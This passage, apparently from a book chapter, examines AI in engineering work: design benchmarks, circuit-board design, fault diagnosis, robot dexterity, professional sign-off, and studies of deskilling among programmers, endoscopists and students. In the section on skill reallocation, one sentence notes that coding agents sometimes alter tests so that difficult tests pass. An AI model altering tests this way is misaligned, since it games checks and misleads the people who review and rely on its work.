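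*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects from the freelance market, which had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. The agents received the same briefs and files as the professionals, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of the projects. By July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), a Chinese news item, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent, up from a previous record of 4.17 per cent. AI work in jewellery design, 2D animation and building drawings had clearly improved but still fell short of human designers' work.

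Some of these projects look like engineering, with categories that include 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD), building and landscape architecture, product design and interior design. The researchers borrowed their categories from the freelance site Upwork, which also has headings for civil, electrical and mechanical engineering, but Mazeika and colleagues list none of these for the final set. The 3D models they show are of objects such as a ring and a pair of earbuds. The judges looked at files on a screen, for 11.4 minutes on average. They could easily catch a floor plan that didn't match the client's sketch, a typical failure in 2025, but they couldn't see the difference between a bracket that sags by 0.1 mm and one that sags by 0.2 mm.

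In one published example, the agent must produce bathroom designs and furniture layouts for a flat, along with lighting, electrical and flooring plans. It receives an official floor plan, photographs of the bathroom and a sheet of extra measurements, so someone had already visited the flat, measured it and decided what to photograph. The brief includes the note "contractor to verify all on site" about the dimensions. The researchers kept only projects whose briefs needed no further information, and left out work that involves talking to the client. These restrictions make the test fair, but they also mean that people had decided what was relevant before the agent started, much as Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the operations for their logic program.

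### Circuits and clock cases

Circuit boards are the clearest case of AI doing design work that ends in a working object. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed, all of which worked without any fixes to their circuitry. A little over a year earlier, Anthropic's models could not reliably lay out a board. According to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026), Claude's work also covered component selection and firmware, the software built into a device. Diode, which designs and makes circuit boards, had earlier helped Anthropic train Claude on electronics, so neither company is a neutral judge, but designing a board that works is a much harder test than producing a drawing that looks right.

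OpenAI made similar claims for GPT-6 Astra. Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, reports that it scored 69.3 per cent, give or take 10, on EEBench, roughly level with Claude Opus 5. EEBench is an electronic design test run by the developers of a board-design tool intended partly for AI agents. When Posch's site, Hackaday, tried language models on similar work in 2024, it concluded that one might as well do it all by hand. Posch still distinguishes a one-off prototype from a product, because several independent engineers normally validate a board, and it must pass stringent tests, before a production run.

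Electronics suits an AI without a body because the parts come with datasheets and connect at defined points, and software can check the connections. Like chess, it belongs to Dreyfus's complex-formal area, where he expected little progress. AI's results in electronics are therefore evidence against his forecast, but they don't affect his argument about the non-formal area.

AI does almost as well on tests of modelling mechanical parts. EconoTimes also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 83.5 per cent on BenchCAD 2.1, a public benchmark of 3D modelling. In practice results vary. *Ever Seen Claude Use Fusion 360?* (Scheffers, 2026) describes a digital clock whose owner, who isn't a mechanical engineer, had language models design the case, "somewhat-successfully". Modelling the steel for the pump bracket would now be the easy part, but somebody would still have to find out which bricks were sound.

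### Finding the fault

Sensors have done some of the work of detecting faults for decades. A damaged ball bearing clicks at a rate set by its geometry and speed. If the outer ring has a pit, a bearing with *n* balls of diameter *d*, whose centers lie on a circle of diameter *D*, clicks (*n*/2) × *f* × (1 − *d*/*D*) times a second when the shaft makes *f* turns a second. With nine balls, each a fifth as wide as the circle, the pump's bearing would click 89 times a second. A sensor monitoring that frequency can detect the pit long before a person could hear it. Robots can also make inspection rounds. Boston Dynamics reports that its four-legged robot Spot makes about 1,800 checks a week at a brewery in Leuven for problems such as overheating motors and air leaks.

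All of this works for faults that somebody has anticipated. Neural networks trained on recordings of bearings need no formula, and many papers report that they classify faults almost perfectly. Jacob Hendriks and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that researchers using one popular set of recordings had often cut them into short pieces and put pieces from the same bearing in both the training and test data. When Hendriks's team put each bearing's recordings in only one of the two, accuracy fell sharply. The networks had partly learned to recognise individual bearings, much as the X-ray network had learned to recognise hospitals.

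Language models differ in that they can draw on the great deal people have written about pumps. Given a vibration at twice the shaft speed, a current model will normally suggest misalignment, mention strain from the pipework as a possible cause, and ask whether anyone has recently worked on the pipes. In effect, it has Orr's dozen stories and Eureka's tips many thousands of times over. The question about recent work is the one that leads to the painters. The technician still has to go and look, but Dreyfus's argument that a machine can't get from pumps to painters loses much of its force once the machine can ask a person in the room. It keeps some force where nobody thinks to mention the paint, or where the model has nobody to ask. Researchers have published much less about how often models get such diagnoses right in working plants than about how well they write programs.

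Choosing a test is a similar problem. The pump may run smoothly when cold and vibrate again once hot water makes the pipe expand, so a reading taken five minutes after the repair may mean very little. According to Newsroom America, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a program can check, but no program can check whether a test is worth running. Designing tests of AI differs from commissioning a pump, which has a standard procedure, so the result applies mostly to testing something new.

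### Hands

Unlike Ace, the table tennis robot, which has one skill and plays on a court full of cameras, a robot that fits a bracket needs many skills and must work in a place that nobody has prepared. Companies trying to build robots for this kind of work train large neural networks on recordings of people operating robots remotely. The trained network then turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements.

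In April 2025, the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence published a test of its robots in unfamiliar homes. After collecting recordings in about a hundred homes and other settings, it put robots running a model called π0.5 into homes that were not among them. The robots put dishes in the sink, put clothes in a basket and tidied beds. They often succeeded but sometimes got stuck, for instance on a type of drawer handle they couldn't grip. This is progress on Dreyfus's objection to Brooks's robots, because nobody had written down what a sink or a dirty plate looks like in each house. However, none of the jobs needed much force or precision.

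Factory work needs precision, but the robots doing it have mostly worked in one place. In November 2025, Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. The robots had to place each part within a few millimetres of its target, at the same station every day. Fitting the bracket would mean working in an unfamiliar place, as in the first example, to tighter tolerances than in the second. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" for the new models, but progress on evaluations doesn't show that a robot could do this work in a plant room.

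Brooks, whose robots of the 1980s had no maps, argued in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that humanoid companies are leaving out the most important sense, touch. They hope to teach robots to use their hands mainly from video, which doesn't record it. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly a thousand of them in each fingertip. Brooks described an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person takes a match and lights it in about seven seconds. When her fingertips are numbed, she fumbles and takes about four times as long, although her eyes and muscles are unaffected. Brooks added that networks succeeded with speech and images because engineers had spent decades learning to capture sound and pictures well, and there is no comparable tradition for touch.

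This is the most specific recent form of the argument from the body, and it makes the testable prediction that robots trained without touch will stay clumsy. Brooks has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, but his evidence doesn't depend on that. The argument's weak point is that a machine may compensate for a missing sense. Ace makes up for much of what a player feels by measuring the ball very quickly, and motors in a robot's joints register some force even when its fingers have no skin. Mechanics do something similar with a torque wrench, which clicks when a bolt reaches a set tightness and so replaces one part of feel with a number, as Vincenti's stick force does. But a practised mechanic can often feel that a rusted bolt is about to shear rather than turn, which no wrench indicates.

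Cheng draws the opposite lesson from robotics, arguing that programmed rules kept failing and that real progress came from trial and error and from imitating people. He and Brooks can both be right, since imitation works only as well as the recording, and a recording without touch misses part of what people do.

### Advice to other people's hands

An AI model that can't use a spanner can still advise someone who can. The most careful test of whether such advice makes up for lack of practice comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

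Collins could have predicted this result from his study of the TEA laser. However, the models tested date from mid-2025, and later ones may do better, particularly those that can watch through a camera while a person works. The trial also tested beginners, whereas the technician with the pump already knows how to align a shaft and could use just a reminder to check the pipe supports.

### Who signs

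The commitment argument applies to the last step, and the law largely supports it. US states license professional engineers, who seal designs for structures such as bridges and public buildings. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids them to sign any plan "not prepared under their direction and control". In Britain anyone can use the title of engineer, and the law instead requires employers to keep equipment safe and in good repair, whoever repairs it. Nobody in either country would seal a drawing of the pump bracket. The technician would sign a work order, and her employer would be responsible if the pipe fell.

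An engineer's signature works only if everyone understands what the engineer is vouching for. In July 1981 two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowded lobby and killed 114 people. In the original design, long rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one, so the nuts under the upper walkway's beams carried only that walkway's weight. The steel fabricator found the long threaded rods awkward and proposed two shorter sets, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. The same nuts then had to carry the weight of both walkways. The engineers' firm stamped the fabricator's drawings as approved and returned them. The fabricator took the stamp to mean that the engineers had checked the connection, while the engineers later said they had expected the fabricator to design it, and neither had calculated the load. Missouri revoked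 the licences of the engineer of record and his project engineer.

That calculation is simple, and a language model asked to compare the two drawings would very likely spot the doubling, partly because engineering courses have taught the case for 40 years. Such a check could have saved 114 lives. The engineer would still have had to answer for the stamp, since a licensing board can end an engineer's career but has no penalty that would matter to a program.

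In a case published in the mid-2020s, the Society's ethics board considered an engineer who used a language model to write a report, which he checked carefully, and AI drafting software to produce design documents, which he only skimmed. The client found inconsistent dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected that he had sealed the drawings without being in what engineers call responsible charge of them, meaning that he had not directed and reviewed the work closely enough to make it his own. It did not object to his using AI.

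This rule would apply even to a program that made fewer mistakes than any human drafter, and the better the program, the more tempting it is to skim its work. The rule also assumes that the person who signs could have found the missing safety feature, as someone who has drawn such things for years probably could.

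## What happens to engineers' skill when AI does the practice

The Dreyfus brothers' stages of skill imply that an engineer who leaves drawing to programs will lose the ability to find what the programs missed, and that her successors will never acquire it.

Suppose a trainee is repairing a vibrating pump and knows the rule that vibration points to misaligned shafts. On Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's account, she gets beyond such rules only by deciding for herself what to check and caring when she is wrong. If she realigns the shafts and the vibration returns within a week, she is embarrassed and looks next at the pipe supports. If she instead does what a language model suggests, she is still following a rule, though a better one than the manual's. If the advice fails, she can blame the model, as a novice driver can blame her instructor's rule. She may therefore repair pumps faster than earlier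 trainees did without ever becoming an expert.

The stages describe how people learn to tell similar situations apart, but not how long they keep the ability. The prediction about experts therefore also assumes that the ability fades without use. If it does, an expert who delegates her diagnoses would slide back towards competence, and employers would be relying on supervisors whose skill nobody was acquiring any more.

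### The control room

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, reached a similar conclusion from industrial plants that run under automatic control. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argues that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly taking over when something goes wrong. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching the automatic controls may have become a beginner again. He takes over only when the process has already gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. If the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or his own overcorrection.

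Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Many of the operators Bainbridge had in mind had once run their plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. Watching a process doesn't replace running it, since even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who have to log readings can write down the numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

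Her theory of skill was quite different from Dreyfus's. She thought an operator who works out how to control a plant uses "a set of propositions about possible process behaviour", which is close to the view Dreyfus spent his career attacking. Both theories hold that skill needs practice, so evidence of deskilling doesn't favour phenomenology over its rivals. Dreyfus's theory adds that no explanation, however good, will take anyone past the early stages of skill.

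### Fifty-two programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience. The participants had to learn Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once, which none of them had used. Everyone had written instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and then a routine that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards they took a quiz without AI.

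The programmers who used AI scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most. The programmers without AI had more practice at it, since their median participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

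| How the programmer used the assistant | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed everything over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
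| Had it check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The group without AI averaged about 67 per cent, so the programmers in the top three rows learned roughly as much as those who worked unaided. But the groups are very small, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the programmers chose their own way of working. Curious people may both ask more questions and learn more, whatever tool they have.

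Nine of the AI users retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and they scored no better than those who pasted. Evidently, using one's hands doesn't by itself make practice instructive. That fits the Dreyfus brothers' emphasis on making choices and caring how they turn out. The two programmers at the top of the table fit it less well, since they let the assistant write the code and learned from explanations. The brothers could reply that explanations help beginners, and that a quiz at the end of an hour tests only the beginning of a skill.

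SICPers' *Opinionated Read* objects that a quiz taken minutes after the task does not measure what people retain, and that nobody measured skill in using the assistant. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, calculates that the AI users were 25 per cent faster if those who retyped code are left out. He accepts that people who delegate learn less from each task, but argues that they may learn more overall by doing more tasks. A programmer who learns 75 per cent as much per task learns the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks.

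The trial's figures count against Goedecke's argument, at least for programmers who delegated everything. Their scores were a little under 60 per cent of the unaided group's, so they would have needed about 1.7 times as many tasks to catch up, but they were only about 1.2 times as fast (19.5 minutes against 23). The coding agents of late 2026 are much faster than GPT-4o, which helps his case. They also leave the user less to do, which is why Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more.

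### Nineteen endoscopists

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined on days without AI in the three months after.

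The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The biggest falls were at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, which could happen by chance, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of adenomas per patient did not fall significantly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

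A Norwegian trial is relevant to Osmani's suggestion because its doctors stopped using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
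|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors did better while using it, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. Some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but temporary, since doctors who use AI on alternate days may come to wait for its marks.

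If so, the doctors kept their ability but their attention changed, and a hospital could correct that by switching the system off for a while. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, joined Budzyń and colleagues in telling critics that the Polish study was meant to generate hypotheses. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the Polish study is still the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

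Pilots have worked with automation for longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automatic systems switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had much more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. Their manual skill had held up better than Bainbridge would have expected, but they had lost some of the judgement that a supervisor needs.

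### Students, and the missing engineers

Larger trials with students have had mixed results, which depend largely on what the AI does for them. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those with an unrestricted chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group in practice but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without AI. Those with an AI tutor that prompted them to work on the problem did 127 per cent better in practice and no worse in the exam.

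Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit even from ordinary chatbots. Under supervision, 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test they took unaided, and part of the gain remained a week later. Students who used AI to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost theirs. Here too the students had chosen how to use it, so the type of use may not explain the difference.

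People may not notice when they have learned nothing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players of a board game did much better with AI advice (27.3 discs out of 64, against 21.5 without), but had no reliable advantage once they played alone. They still rated their success higher than unaided players rated theirs. This matters for the Dreyfus argument because a learner who feels she has succeeded won't feel the failure she is supposed to learn from.

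There is much less evidence about people who design or repair physical things. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) surveyed about 100 students at the start and end of a term, and states that its results can't support causal conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) holds that students cannot acquire physical intuition from digital tools alone, which is plausible but based on teaching experience rather than a trial. Nobody seems to have studied machinists or maintenance technicians the way Shen and Tamkin studied programmers.

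### Skill that moves

Engineers have given up skills before without obvious harm. A slide rule gives the digits of an answer but not the decimal point. An engineer working out the load on a pump bracket would read off 9 and 4 and have to judge for herself that the answer was 94 kg, not 9.4 or 940. Pocket calculators made that judgement unnecessary in the 1970s. Computer-aided design later made neat lettering and uniform pen lines unnecessary, and draughtsmen learned instead to build models that other people could alter.

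In August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A platform sank in a Norwegian fjord during a test because a computer analysis had underestimated the shear forces in some of its walls by nearly half. The owners needed a replacement quickly, so the designers didn't wait for new computer results and instead used the hand methods with which they had designed the first platforms of this type about 20 years earlier. The new base worked. The designers had kept their skill through years of using computers, which is evidence against rapid deskilling. But they had it only because they had once worked without computers, as Bainbridge's operators had.

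In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this kind of change "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for polyps can take more care to expose the whole bowel wall and to judge which growths matter. Similarly, the professional software engineers in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) thought they were spending less time writing code and that their work had shifted modestly towards checking it.

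Directing AI could itself be a practice in the Dreyfus brothers' sense. An engineer who has reviewed hundreds of an agent's changes may become suspicious when a difficult test passes at once, because agents sometimes alter the test. She learned this by once approving such a change herself, not by following a rule. Under the brothers' stage model, she could become an expert at directing agents, but this would not make her an expert at the work they do. Expertise in directing may be enough if the important faults are visible in what she reviews. It may not be enough if they are hidden from her, as when someone supervises pump repairs through written reports and never sees the fresh paint over the bolt holes.

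Collins's work suggests another defence of supervisors who have never practised, but it depends on other people practising. He learned to talk like a gravitational-wave physicist from people who did the physics, without doing it himself. If nobody practises, the next supervisor has only the records and the machine to learn from.

### When the lost skill matters

Whether a supervisor still needs the old skill depends on how reliable the program is. Suppose a program gets 10 per cent of jobs wrong and a skilled supervisor catches 80 per cent of the errors, so that 2 per cent of jobs go out faulty. After years of delegation, she catches only 20 per cent. If the program's error rate has fallen to 1 per cent by then, only 0.8 per cent of jobs go out faulty, and customers are no worse off than before. If it has fallen only to 5 per cent, 4 per cent go out faulty, twice as many as before. The break-even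 point is an error rate of 2.5 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they illustrate what each side must show. Those who fear deskilling need to show that people who delegate catch fewer of the AI's errors, and that the AI isn't improving fast enough to make up for it. Lower quiz scores are only indirect evidence that people catch fewer errors. Those who expect a new expertise need to show that people who learned by directing AI catch errors about as well as people who learned by doing the work. Hardly anyone has yet learned only by directing AI, so that evidence may take years to arrive. Those who expect a new expertise also have to consider rare, very damaging failures, which an average rate hides.

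Employers may also be employing fewer beginners. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, and warns of a shortage of senior developers in five to ten years. AI is probably not the only cause, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) calls the situation a "Catch-22" because using AI well takes experience that people used to get by doing the work AI now does.

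### Practice on purpose

Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if managers dismissed that idea, training them on simulators. Because simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, she also recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

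Airlines have gone furthest in making time for practice. Their pilots train regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have crews fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule similar periods without AI, and to record doctors' results with and without it separately. Goedecke suspects that software engineers may one day have to spend a fifth of their time studying their own code. He observes that employers pay them to deliver software, not to learn, so somebody would have to decide the study time was worth paying for.

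The evidence that AI can help people learn is better in teaching. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students over three semesters. Students did better in supervised, in-person exams when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested a system that builds practice environments for learners, who gained about half a standard deviation more from it than from a plain assistant. The margin of error was wide, though, and the system's advantage over an AI that acted as a teacher could have been chance. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that help working programmers keep learning while the agents do the work.

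Such tools can give learners problems to solve and let them fail safely, but they are less good at exposing learners to the consequences of their mistakes. A trainee who misdiagnoses a simulated pump can start again, and no factory loses its cooling water. If the Dreyfus brothers were right about involvement, she also needs to work on real pumps, for an employer who will let her make mistakes while someone more experienced is near enough to step in.
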